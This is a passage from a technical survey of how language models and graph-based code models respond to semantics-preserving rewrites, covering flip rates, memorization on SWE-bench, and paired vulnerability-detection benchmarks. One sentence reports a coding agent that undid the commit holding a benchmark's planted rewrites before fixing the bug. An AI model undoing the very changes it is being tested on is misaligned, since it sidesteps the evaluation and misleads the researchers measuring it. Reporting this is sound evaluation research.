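If a is 2 and b is 4, the score is 0.5. A score near 1 means the labels form tight, separate groups, and a score near 0 means they overlap. On device mapping, embeddings from both kinds of graph separated the labels better than those from the 7-billion-parameter StarCoder, which scored near zero. On algorithm classification, StarCoder and ProGraML both scored near zero, and the syntax trees did worse.

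The second result is a poor test of invariance. Pyda and colleagues use it as one because they expect programs for the same algorithm to have similar embeddings, and by that standard ProGraML did no better than text. But two people's programs for the same algorithm are not rewrites of each other, and they can differ in what they print or how they handle unusual inputs. The score also compares each program with the most similar of 103 other algorithms, so it can be near zero even if a classifier can tell the algorithms apart. Measuring how far a program's embedding shifts when its identifiers are renamed would be a more direct test.

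According to *Software Vulnerability Detection Using a Lightweight Graph Neural Network* (2026), graph networks have performed worse than language models in benchmark studies of vulnerability detection, although they take much less computing power to run.

### Using a graph to choose what the model reads

A graph can help a language model even if the model never receives it. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, use a code property graph to select the lines that a language model needs to judge whether a program is vulnerable. Their system works in four steps:

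1. A language model reads the program and writes a query for Joern. In one example, the query looks for paths from a variable called `len` to a function call that is unsafe if nothing checks the size of a buffer first.
2. Joern runs the query on the program's graph and returns the matching execution paths.
3. Two more queries add the variables that appear on the same lines as a path, and then everything that can affect the path or those variables. The result is called a slice.
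4. A second language model reads the slice and answers "vulnerable" or "safe".

Both models have 32 billion parameters, and the researchers trained each one further for its task. Slicing removed 68% to 91% of the code, depending on the dataset.

On SVEN, a set of real security fixes that neither model had trained on, the system was right 60.2% of the time, while four older detectors scored between 33% and 51%. The system's F1 was 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the best of the older detectors, but F1 can be high for a detector that often answers "vulnerable". Half of the SVEN functions are vulnerable, so a detector that always answered "vulnerable" would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

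Lekssays and colleagues then tested four semantics-preserving transformations: renaming the function's parameters to random tokens, inserting code that never runs, moving the function's body into a separate function, and removing comments. Removing comments had no effect because the slices contain none. The table shows results for the other three on two datasets. Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the system found.

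| Dataset | Rewrite | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeVul | none | 72.5% | 100% | 45.0% | 0.62 |
| | rename parameters | 73.8% | 100% | 47.5% | 0.64 |
| | insert dead code | 66.5% | 100% | 32.5% | 0.49 |
| | move body to a new function | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 0.68 |
| SVEN | none | 60.2% | 55.9% | 95.3% | 0.70 |
| | rename parameters | 55.5% | 54.9% | 69.8% | 0.61 |
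| | insert dead code | 62.2% | 62.8% | 62.8% | 0.63 |
| | move body to a new function | 62.2% | 58.6% | 86.8% | 0.70 |

On FormAI, a third dataset made up of programs written by language models, F1 stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. Lekssays and colleagues conclude that their system is robust because its slices capture semantic relationships instead of surface features.

The answers were much less stable than the F1 scores suggest. The PrimeVul test set has 40 vulnerable and 40 safe functions. Without rewriting, the system flagged 18 functions, all of them vulnerable. After the function's body was moved, it flagged 40, 27 vulnerable and 13 safe. At least 22 of the 80 answers therefore changed, a flip rate of at least 27.5%, even though accuracy fell by only five points and F1 rose. On SVEN, renaming the parameters changed the answer for at least a quarter of the vulnerable functions.

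The experiment also provides little evidence about the graph's contribution, because the researchers rewrote the slices after Joern had produced them. It therefore tested only the second language model, which reads ordinary code with ordinary names. Rewriting the original programs could have given better or worse results. Joern might have left dead code out of the slice, since nothing on the path depends on it. But the first model's queries can contain names from the program, so after a renaming it has to change its query to match, and this form of equivariance isn't guaranteed. Lekssays and colleagues didn't rewrite any programs for the older detectors, so we can't tell whether slicing made the system more stable than a text-based model.

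### Giving the model the graph as text

Graphs can also go directly into the prompt. In *Representation Matters*, Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026) gave one language model, Qwen3.6-Plus, 107 C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, each in ten forms. They asked it whether each function had a particular type of flaw, such as an integer overflow. Of the functions, 55 were vulnerable and 52 were safe.

| Content of the prompt | Accuracy |
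|---|---|
| Syntax tree and dependence graph | 83.2% |
| Syntax tree and control-flow graph | 80.4% |
| Control-flow graph and dependence graph | 73.8% |
| Source code and all three graphs | 73.5% |
| Syntax tree | 72.1% |
| Source code and syntax tree | 69.3% |
| Dependence graph | 69.0% |
| Control-flow graph | 68.0% |
| Source code and dependence graph | 65.7% |
| Source code | 53.5% |

With source code alone, the model did little better than the 51.4% accuracy it would have reached by always answering "vulnerable". The accuracies exclude the 5% of replies that gave no usable answer. Each is based on about 100 replies, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the 30-point gap between the first and last rows is too large to be explained that way.

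The graphs may not be the reason for this gap. Stoltman and colleagues turned each graph into text by listing its nodes by line number, with each node's type and code. A "graph" prompt therefore contained most of the function's code in its original order, with some annotations. It included at most 15 dependency links, without their edge types.

The source-code prompts, however, could include code from the rest of the file. They were twice as long on average, and the researchers had to shorten 44% of them to fit a length limit, compared with 11% of the graph prompts. Longer prompts also left less room for worked examples. For one function from the remote-desktop program FreeRDP, all six graph prompts led to the correct answer, "safe". All three prompts that combined graphs with source code led to the wrong answer because the model focused on a size calculation in a different routine. These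 prompts were well within the length limit, so shortening didn't cause the error.

The study shows that the model does better with a short, focused prompt than with a long one. Testing whether the edges help would require comparing the graph prompts with prompts that contain only the target function's source code.

### Why a graph loses its invariance when written as text

Stoltman and colleagues didn't rewrite the functions, but their format shows what would happen if they did. Renaming `total` would change every row that mentions it, and swapping the two declarations would change the order of the rows. The dependence graph of `sum` is the same before and after the swap, yet a text that lists its nodes and data-flow edges is not:

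```
Original                        After the swap
1: total = 0                    1: i = 0
2: i = 0                        2: total = 0
3: i <= n                       3: i <= n
4: total += a[i]                4: total += a[i]
5: i++                          5: i++
6: return total                 6: return total
1->4 1->6 2->3 2->4 2->5        1->3 1->4 1->5 2->4 2->6
4->4 4->6 5->3 5->4 5->5        4->4 4->6 5->3 5->4 5->5
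```

Writing a graph as text requires numbering its nodes and listing its edges in some order, although the graph itself has none. There are 6! × 10!, or about 2.6 billion, ways to do this for a graph with six nodes and ten edges. A graph network gives the same output for all of them because it adds up messages without regard to order. A language model receives a different sequence of tokens for each one and has to learn that the differences don't matter, just as it does with source code.

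In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models learn this. They asked 49 kinds of question about graphs, such as the shortest path between two nodes, and used 100 graphs for each kind. They tested six models: Qwen with 3 and 7 billion parameters, versions of both with extra training on graph questions (called G1), and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 and 120 billion parameters. The models always chose the most probable next token, so only a change in the prompt could change an answer.

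Herbst and colleagues randomly renumbered the nodes of each graph ten times. Accuracy changed more for the G1 models than for the Qwen models they came from, partly because G1 had learned patterns in the numbering. For example, one task asks for the largest set of pairings between two groups of nodes. In the original data, the first group always had the numbers 1 to x and the second group had the rest. G1 had learned to rely on this and did worse once the numbers were mixed. For questions with a numerical answer, G1's answers varied less than Qwen's, but the researchers attribute most of this to G1 being right more often.

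They also wrote the same list of edges in four formats: a plain sentence, JSON, and code for two graph libraries. For each question type, they calculated the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the formats, then averaged the standard deviations.

| Model | Standard deviation across four formats |
|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 5.98 points |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 5.86 points |
| G1, 3 billion | 9.69 points |
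| G1, 7 billion | 10.51 points |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 5.41 points |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | 3.45 points |

The extra training roughly doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the original format, from 34% to 69%, but also made accuracy depend more on the format. One of the two library formats accounts for most of G1's variation. The largest model was the most stable and reached 88% in three of the four formats.

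Changing the order of the edges also hurt the G1 models most. In a sorted list, all the edges that start at a node are next to each other, so the model can find the node's neighbours in one place. After shuffling, it has to search the whole list. Shuffling did much less harm to a list that groups each node's neighbours, which keeps them together in any order.

These graphs contain no code, so the figures don't show how much a language model's prediction about a program would vary. In a program graph, labels such as `total += a[i]` identify most nodes whatever their numbers, which should make renumbering easier to ignore. But the labels also contain names from the code, so renaming changes the text, as does reordering.

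### Feeding the graph in as vectors

A graph network can instead turn the graph into vectors for the language model, so nobody has to write the graph out. *Modeling Code* (Nichols, Parasyris and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from Pyda's research group, did this with a more detailed graph of compiler code. The language model's input is one vector for the whole graph, then one for each node, then the source code tokens. The researchers trained the graph network but not the language model.

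Combining the language model with a graph network made it more accurate at device mapping and algorithm classification, and better at translating code between parallel programming systems. Vulnerability detection was tested on pairs of flawed and repaired programs, and a model got credit only if it judged both programs in a pair correctly. This is a good test of whether a model can tell flawed code from repaired code. The combined model beat the language model alone, but the graph network alone did slightly better than both.

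Nichols and colleagues argue that the graphs of two programs that do the same thing "would be identical", while a language model may represent the programs very differently. They didn't rewrite any programs to test this. As the previous section showed, graphs of compiler code can change under many harmless edits. Even if the graph stayed the same, the combined model's input would still change, because renaming `total` changes the source tokens that follow the graph's vectors. The node vectors also come in some order, so numbering matters again once the language model processes them in sequence.

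In another experiment, they removed one type of edge at a time and retrained the graph network. Without control-flow edges, accuracy on device mapping fell by only four points. Removing these edges keeps the graph the same when the two declarations in `sum` trade places, but it also hides some differences in behaviour. Their graphs come from unoptimised compiler code, where only control-flow edges record whether a variable is read before or after it is updated. Without them, the original `sum` would have the same graph as the broken version that runs `i++` before `total += a[i]`. Since accuracy fell so little, the benchmark hardly tests whether a model can tell such programs apart.

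Other researchers have connected graphs and language models in different ways:

- *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) trains a graph network on 270,000 code graphs and then a second module that turns its output into prompt vectors for an unchanged language model.
- *CGP-Tuning* (2025) also adds trainable prompt vectors to the code's tokens, and uses the code property graph to shape them for vulnerability detection.
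- *Code Graph Model (CGM)* (2025) turns the nodes of a whole repository's graph into tokens and lets each one draw only on its neighbours in the graph, which makes attention work much like message passing.
- *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) computes a vector g from a graph of how untrusted data moves through a program and a vector t from its code, and gives both to one classifier.

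The last design shows why adding a graph doesn't make a model invariant. Suppose the classifier computes the score u·g + v·t, where g is the graph vector, t is the text vector, and u and v are learned weights. A rename that leaves the graph unchanged keeps g fixed but moves the text vector from t to t′, so the score changes by v·(t′ − t). The graph adds a stable term, which may make the verdict less likely to change, but it doesn't cancel the change in the text term. The score is invariant only if v·(t′ − t) is zero for every such rename, and when the classifier needs the text for its accuracy, training doesn't specifically favor weights with this property.

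### One measurement under renaming

Kaouthar El Idrissi, Zulkoski and Hamdaqa (2026), in *PLMGH*, measured how much a graph helps when names change. They ran a language model over a program and gave each node of the program's syntax tree the average of the final hidden states of the tokens that node covers. A graph network then processed the tree and made the prediction. They combined three language models with three kinds of graph network and compared the hybrids with the language models alone, both frozen and fine-tuned on the task.

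They trained all the models on the original Devign functions, then tested them on the usual test set and on a version that replaces the programmer's names for variables, functions and types with placeholders. The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises a detector's precision across all thresholds. Guessing would score about 46%, the share of functions that are vulnerable. The hybrid figures are averages over the three graph networks.

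| Language model (parameters) | Frozen | Hybrid | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) | 67.4% → 62.9% | 65.1% → 60.8% | 68.1% → 63.7% |
| StarCoder2 (3 billion) | 69.8% → 63.5% | 71.9% → 64.7% | 73.8% → 61.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (0.5 billion) | 70.0% → 63.8% | 73.5% → 70.1% | 73.0% → 64.6% |

With Qwen, the hybrids lost 3.4 points and the frozen model lost 6.2, so the graph roughly halved the loss. With DeepSeek, both lost about the same amount. With StarCoder, the hybrids lost 7.3 points and the frozen model lost 6.4, although Kaouthar El Idrissi and colleagues write that hybrids lost less for both StarCoder and Qwen. Fine-tuned StarCoder lost the most, 12.3 points, which would be consistent with it having learned to rely on names in the training data. But the researchers trained each fine-tuned model only once, and each of the others three times.

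Replacing names doesn't change the syntax tree's shape or node types, so the hybrids' losses come entirely from the node vectors, which the language model computed from text that includes the names. Some of the loss may be reasonable, because a placeholder removes information that a human reviewer might also use, such as a function name that describes the function's purpose.

Kaouthar El Idrissi and colleagues also trained the graph networks without a language model, so that the nodes carried only their grammatical type and their position in the tree. Renaming can't affect these networks. On Devign they scored between 51.2% and 55.7%, not far above guessing and well below what every hybrid scored after renaming. On Java250, where the task is to recognise which of 250 programming problems a program solves, they reached an F1 of up to 0.91, slightly better than the best frozen language model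 at 0.90, while the best hybrid reached 0.98. The shape of a program's syntax tree is a good clue to which problem the program solves but a poor one to whether it is vulnerable. Leaving all names out of the graph therefore makes predictions on Devign stable under renaming, but the networks lose most of their ability to find flaws.

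## Do models give different answers about rewritten code?

Models do give different answers about rewritten code, including the strongest models tested. Between about 1% and 30% of answers change from right to wrong or from wrong to right, depending on the model, the task and the rewrite.

The problem is older than today's language models. Rabin, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *On the Generalizability of Neural Program Models*, tested nine small neural networks that predict a Java method's name from its body. They rewrote the methods in six ways and counted how often the predicted name changed. The network code2vec correctly predicted `compareTo` for one method, but predicted `getCount` after they renamed a parameter from `other` to `var0`.

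All of the networks changed some of their predictions when the code was rewritten, even if the rewrite only renamed a variable or swapped two independent statements. Networks that used data and control dependences changed their predictions less than those that used only syntax trees, and a larger training set reduced the changes in most cases.

Rabin and colleagues also sorted the outcomes into five types. A prediction can stay right, stay the same wrong name, change from right to wrong, change from wrong to right, or change from one wrong name to another.

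### Accuracy can rise while right answers break

The flip rate here is the share of answers that change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, when the code is rewritten. Because these gains and losses cancel in average accuracy, the flip rate can be much larger than the change in accuracy, but never smaller.

In *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations*, Aditi (2026) asked two open code models to write one assertion for each of 295 assignments in 40 designs written in SystemVerilog, a language for describing computer hardware. An assertion is a formal statement that a tool can check against the design, and each one had to state exactly when the assignment happens. Aditi then renamed everything in the designs to neutral names such as `id_000` and asked the models again.

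The accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, rose 9.8 points, from 53.9% to 63.7%, but its flip rate was 30.8%. Of its 159 originally right answers, 31 (19.5%) became wrong, while 60 wrong answers became right, for a total of 188 right answers.

Across both models and three kinds of rewrite, 9.7% to 27.0% of the originally correct answers became wrong. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. However, 40 designs is a small sample, and the 295 answers are not independent because each model wrote all the assertions for a design in a single response.

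The flip rate also can't exceed the two error rates added together, because an answer can flip only if the model is wrong about one of the two versions. A model that is right about 99% of the original programs and 98% of the rewritten ones can flip on at most 3%. A model that is right about 66% and 61% could flip on anywhere from 5% to 73%. A small drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence that a very accurate model is stable, but almost no evidence that a mediocre one is.

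### Predicting what a program returns

Output prediction is a convenient test of invariance. The model receives a function and an input and must state what the function returns, so a semantics-preserving rewrite of the function always has the same correct answer. CruxEval, a widely used benchmark for this task, has 800 short Python functions.

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, rewrote the CruxEval functions in two ways. In one version, they replaced all names with common names from popular Python projects, which usually didn't fit the function. In the other, they swapped operands or blocks, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, or inserted dead code. The table shows accuracy for five of the 14 models they tested.

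| Model | Original | Renamed | Other rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8 billion parameters) | 66.1% | 61.3% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 37.9% | 34.6% | 34.6% |

If both columns cover the same functions, renaming flipped between 1% and 2.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers and between 23% and 25% of GPT-5.2's. Spiess and colleagues conclude that most of the open models were fairly robust. Those models' accuracy fell only slightly, but at these levels of accuracy, the share of answers that flipped could be much larger than the drop in accuracy.

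Two other experiments suggest that GPT-5.2's problem isn't specific to rewritten code. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 79.6% when the researchers changed only the inputs, and to 76.2% when they only added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. Spiess and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 Nano lost less accuracy because compressing a model can make it less prone to overfitting. Another possibility is that GPT-5.2's 99.1% depended on the exact functions, inputs and prompt of a public benchmark, which its training data may have included. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

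In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) used CruxEval and 479 programs from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They applied five rewrites and tested nine models. Most of the models could retry up to five times after a wrong answer.

The reported drops in score reach 70 points. The largest came from loop unrolling, which moves a loop's last iterations to after the loop. On LiveCodeBench, this cut GPT-5.2's score from 97.1% to 29.0% and Gemini 3's from 100% to 29.6%.

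The true drops are probably much smaller. The scores are shares of all distinct programs in the benchmark, but a program without a suitable loop has no unrolled version. If such programs count as failures, even a perfect model would lose points. This would explain why all nine models kept a similar share of their original scores after unrolling, between 24% and 33% on LiveCodeBench and between 25% and 32% on CruxEval. Models of such different ability would be unlikely to all lose about the same proportion by misunderstanding the code, but they would if only about 30% of the programs could be unrolled.

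Renaming applies to nearly every program, so its results are more informative. GPT-5.2 improved slightly on both benchmarks, by 1.5 points and 1.0 point. Gemini 3 fell from 100% to 68.1% on LiveCodeBench and from 76.8% to 66.2% on CruxEval. Spiess and colleagues found the opposite for the two models.

Which of the two models is more robust to renaming seems to depend on details of the experiment, which differ between the studies. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska used random strings such as `eAJMfVcq` as new names, asked for an explanation of at most 1,000 tokens, and made up to two rewritten versions of each program, which may have given a model two chances to solve it.

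Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had programmers read the models' explanations of their correct answers on LiveCodeBench. The explanation was wrong in 55.1% of cases for Llama 3.2 and 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder, but in only 0.2% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. In one case, Qwen2.5-Coder wrote that a loop with the condition `1 < 1` runs once. It corrected itself after feedback, but failed all five attempts when the researchers renamed one variable in the same program.

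A model can explain one version of a program soundly and still give a wrong answer about another. Almost all of Gemini 3's explanations were sound, but it failed on nearly a third of the LiveCodeBench programs after renaming.

### Keeping an answer that should change

Models also make the opposite mistake of giving the same answer after a program's behaviour has changed. In *An Empirical Study on Capability of Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2024) started from a Java function called `belowZero`, which adds up a list of deposits and withdrawals and returns true if the balance ever falls below zero. They removed the check, so the function returned true for any list that wasn't empty. The small model phi-2 still summarised it as returning true if the sum of the operations is below zero. An analysis suggested that the function's name was among the tokens that influenced the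 summary.

A model that relies on a function's name can make both kinds of mistake. It changes its answer when only the name changes, as with `var0`, and keeps its answer when the logic changes and the answer should too.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested four models, including GPT-3.5, on summarising code, naming functions and predicting outputs. They applied eight kinds of edit, some that preserved the code's behaviour and some that changed it. They measured robustness as the average similarity between a model's outputs before and after a behaviour-preserving edit, and sensitivity as one minus that similarity for a behaviour-changing edit. The models were more robust than sensitive.

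This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because even a perfect model would get a low sensitivity score on some tasks. Correct summaries of the two versions of `belowZero` would both describe a function that takes a list and returns true under some condition, so they would still be similar.

Asking directly whether two programs are equivalent avoids this problem. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2025) built the benchmark SeqCoBench to do this in *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* They took short Python programs with unit tests, applied more than 20 kinds of edit, and labelled each pair of original and edited programs by whether the edit preserves behaviour. The language models they tested were hardly better at telling equivalent pairs from non-equivalent ones than classical scores that count matching text.

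Our example `sum` shows why a text-matching score isn't enough to judge equivalence. The rename changes more of the text than the repair does, so any threshold loose enough to correctly accept the renamed version as equivalent also wrongly accepts the repaired one.

CETBench, the benchmark from *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*, shows how newer models' mistakes are split between the two kinds. It takes pairs of Python solutions to contest problems and applies one to five edits to each pair. Each of its seven types of edit has a harmless and a harmful form. For example, reordering two statements is harmless if they are independent and harmful if one depends on the other. Tests confirm that each edit has the intended effect.

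In the simplest pairs, both programs are copies of the same solution before the edits. All five models in the table recognised at least 99% of the unedited copies as equivalent. The table shows how often the models were right after the edits, based on 200 pairs of each kind.

| Model | Right after harmless edits | Right after harmful edits |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder (6.7 billion parameters) | 99.5% | 0.0% |
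| Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion) | 98.0% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.5% | 93.0% |

DeepSeek-Coder called almost every pair equivalent, so it was nearly invariant but could not distinguish harmless edits from real changes. The newer models were far better at detecting real changes. GPT-5.1 detected the most but also called 19 of the 200 harmlessly edited pairs different, compared with 6 for GPT-4o and 3 for GPT-5-nano.

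GPT-5.1 was even more likely to judge two programs non-equivalent when they came from different correct solutions to the same problem. It recognised only 54.8% of these pairs as equivalent after harmless edits, and rejected 92.6% after harmful ones. Some of the correct rejections were probably made for the wrong reason. People who read the reasoning that models wrote for such pairs found many cases where the model rejected the pair because the algorithms differed, which was harmless, and missed the error that the edit had introduced.

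With equivalent and non-equivalent pairs weighted equally, GPT-5.1's accuracy was 84.7% before the edits and 83.9% after them. This average again obscures most of the change, because accuracy fell on the copied programs and rose on pairs that the edits had made different.

The wording of the question causes some failures to notice a change. Spiess and colleagues gave models inputs that make a CruxEval function stop with an error. GPT-5.2 predicted the right error 14.8% of the time with the benchmark's usual prompt, which doesn't mention errors, and 80.6% of the time with an added instruction and an example about errors.

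### Agents that repair whole repositories

The programs discussed so far are mostly short, and the model answers in one step or a few. A coding agent instead receives a description of a bug in a large project and has to fix it. The agent combines a language model with a scaffold, software that lets the model search files, edit them and run tests. Because an agent can run the code to check its conclusions, it might depend less on how the code looks.

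Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested this with 14 transformations on 54 real bugs from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the newer SWE-bench Pro. They checked the transformations by applying each one at every possible place in three large Python projects, and all of the roughly 43,000 tests gave the same results as before.

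For each bug, a program picked three of the 14 transformations at random and applied them to the files that the fix has to change and to a random selection of other files. Two of the transformations add decoys. One adds an unused method with a name from the bug description, so that an agent searching for the name finds useless code.

An agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next even when the code is the same, so a single changed result doesn't show that the rewrite had an effect. Mahmud and colleagues therefore ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. With two scaffolds and four models, this came to 17,280 runs.

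The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 combinations of scaffold, model and benchmark, and the largest fall was 6.7 points. In six of the 16, the fall was statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. The effect is real but small on average:

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | 1.25 points | 1.88 points |
| OpenCode | 1.65 points | 3.65 points |

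Losses vary widely between systems, which the averages don't show. Qwen 3.6-27B was the most robust of the four models with the mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Verified, losing 0.2 points, but the least robust with OpenCode on the same bugs, losing 5.2 points. Claude Opus 4.5 had the smallest loss of the four models with OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, but the largest loss of all with the mini-SWE agent on the same benchmark. Three bugs account for about two-thirds of that largest loss, which makes it hard to predict how an agent would behave in another repository.

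Rewriting the code also raised the cost of successful runs by up to 23% on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the agents read more text at each step. Transcripts show some of the reasons. Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a word from a bug description and found several of the planted decoys. Some agents tidied the odd-looking code. One agent based on MiniMax M2.5 noticed in the project's history that the latest commit had added the strange code, and undid that commit before making its fix. Such a run tests the agent on nearly the original code, so the true effect of the rewrites may be somewhat larger.

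### How much is memory?

An agent might do better on the original repository because its model has memorized it. SWE-bench Verified uses popular open-source projects, whose code, bug reports and fixes are public. A rewrite makes the code look unfamiliar, so an agent's score could drop because the model can't use what it memorized, as well as because it understands the code poorly.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested what models remember about the tasks. They gave each model a task's identification number and a few pieces of the bug description, without access to the repository, then revealed more pieces in stages. Experts looked for details in the answers that weren't in the prompt. Every model showed signs of remembering more than 65% of the tasks, and for more than 18% it could recall parts of the actual fix or its tests.

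The researchers then disguised the repositories in four ways. They reworded the bug description, renamed the project's own files, classes and functions, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug. The renaming is consistent throughout a project, so `QuerySet`, a central class of the web framework Django, might become `LedgerSuite` everywhere. The table shows how many of the 500 bugs the agents fixed.

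| Model | Original | Renaming only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

Chen and colleagues ran the Gemini model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorization, which may be why its loss of 14.4 points is the largest. Renaming accounts for most of the loss in two of the other models and more than half in the third. Reordering definitions and rewriting the code near the bug each caused a loss of 0.8 to 3.4 points. Mahmud and colleagues found similar losses, but their transformations renamed only local variables, so the familiar names of classes and files remained.

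The best evidence that GPT-5.4-mini relies on memory comes from 110 bugs that appeared after its release. The model fixed 17.27% of them in the original repositories and the same share in the disguised ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that the disguise doesn't make the tasks inherently harder, and that the losses on older bugs come from removing familiar cues.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test was small. The 17.27% rate is 19 bugs out of 110. On the older bugs, GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes. The same proportional loss here would be four or five bugs, which chance could easily hide. Chen and colleagues also ran this test with only one model.

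Renaming may also remove useful information that has nothing to do with memory. `QuerySet` tells a programmer who has never seen Django that the class probably holds the results of a query, while `LedgerSuite` is misleading. The disguise made the model read 22% more tokens on the newer bugs and 255% more on the older ones. Familiarity probably explains much of the extra reading on the older bugs, but the two sets of tasks differ in other ways too.

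In one case from Django, the agent took 37 actions to fix the original bug and 217 to fix the disguised version, and it submitted the same patch both times. The agent could solve the problem from the code alone, but it took much longer to find the right place.

A study of shorter repair tasks also points to memorization. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to fix faulty Java functions, then to fix versions of them with synonyms for the names and other rewrites that people had judged natural. On Defects4J, a widely used collection of old bugs, success rates fell by 4.1% (GPT-4o) to 15.98% (Llama 3.1). The effects were smaller on GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023.

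The drops also correlated strongly with how predictable the original code was to the model. De Koning and colleagues measured predictability with the loss that language models minimise in training. A low loss can mean the model has seen the code before, but it can also mean the code is typical. Rewriting typical code would make it less typical and perhaps harder for the model, even if the model had no memory of that particular bug. The correlation therefore supports memory as an explanation but doesn't prove it.

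Memorisation can't fully explain the agents' drops in performance. Mahmud and colleagues found larger average drops on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified with both scaffolds, although Pro is newer and models have had less opportunity to memorise it. In Aditi's experiment, renaming made one model more accurate overall, an improvement that disrupting memorisation could not cause.

### Do stronger models change their answers less?

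In the tests published so far, flip rates do not reliably fall as models become more capable. The most capable models tested date from late 2025 or early 2026, and none of the studies covers a model released in autumn 2026, so it is unknown whether this holds for the strongest current models.

Within a single study, the weaker model is sometimes more stable. After renaming on CruxEval, GPT-5 Nano lost about three points, while GPT-5.2, a larger and newer model, lost 23. On CETBench, GPT-5.1 mistook harmless edits for real changes more often than GPT-4o did. In tests by Li and colleagues, larger models flipped their answers only slightly less often than smaller ones when spaces were added, and no less often when the style of names changed.

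Capability clearly helps a model notice that a program's behaviour has changed, as the rise from 0% to 93% on CETBench's harmful edits shows. Some capable models are also close to invariant on some tasks, as Gemini 3 Pro was in one of the two CruxEval studies.

The flip rate can't exceed the sum of a model's error rates on the original and rewritten programs, so a model that answers almost every question correctly about both must have a low flip rate. High accuracy on the original benchmark alone doesn't guarantee a low flip rate, as GPT-5.2's results show. A useful test of a new model would therefore measure its accuracy on rewritten programs that it can't have seen in training, and count the individual answers that change.

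## How does this affect vulnerability detection?

Vulnerability detection requires a model to distinguish flawed code from repaired code and to ignore rewrites that leave the flaw in place. Text-based models are weak at both. Models that see one function at a time usually give the flawed and repaired versions the same verdict, and they change some verdicts after rewrites that preserve the flaw. Agents that search a whole project can do better, and language models have found previously unknown flaws that traditional tools miss, but rewriting the code also makes agents less successful.

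The function `sum` shows why security is the hard case. The rename changes more of its text than the repair does but leaves the vulnerability in place. A detector that flagged functions for resembling known vulnerable code would therefore be more confident that the repaired version is vulnerable than that the renamed one is, even though it should flag only the renamed one.

A model can do well on other tasks, such as code search and summarization, without noticing the `<=`. Someone searching for code that adds up an array would be happy with either version, and a summary such as "returns the sum of the elements" fits both.

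### Testing a function together with its repair

Researchers often test detectors on a mix of vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones. Risse and Böhme instead tested them on vulnerable functions and the patched versions of those functions. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they found that the best models of the time had overfitted to features unrelated to the vulnerability and couldn't tell the two versions apart. PrimeVul, a dataset of C and C++ functions from security fixes, has a test set of such pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it labels both functions correctly.

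Newer models still do badly on this test. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) gave 68 models one function at a time and asked whether it was vulnerable. Seven of the models, accessed through commercial services, got between 6% and 25% of pairs right on each of six benchmarks. The table shows six of the seven on the largest benchmark, which has 1,000 pairs.

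| Model | Right on both | Flags both | Clears both | Wrong on both | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.2% | 67.4% | 18.8% | 5.6% | 0.61 |

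F1 hides the problem. Suppose a detector ignores its input and flags every function with probability p. Among n vulnerable and n safe functions it correctly flags pn, wrongly flags pn and misses (1 − p)n, so

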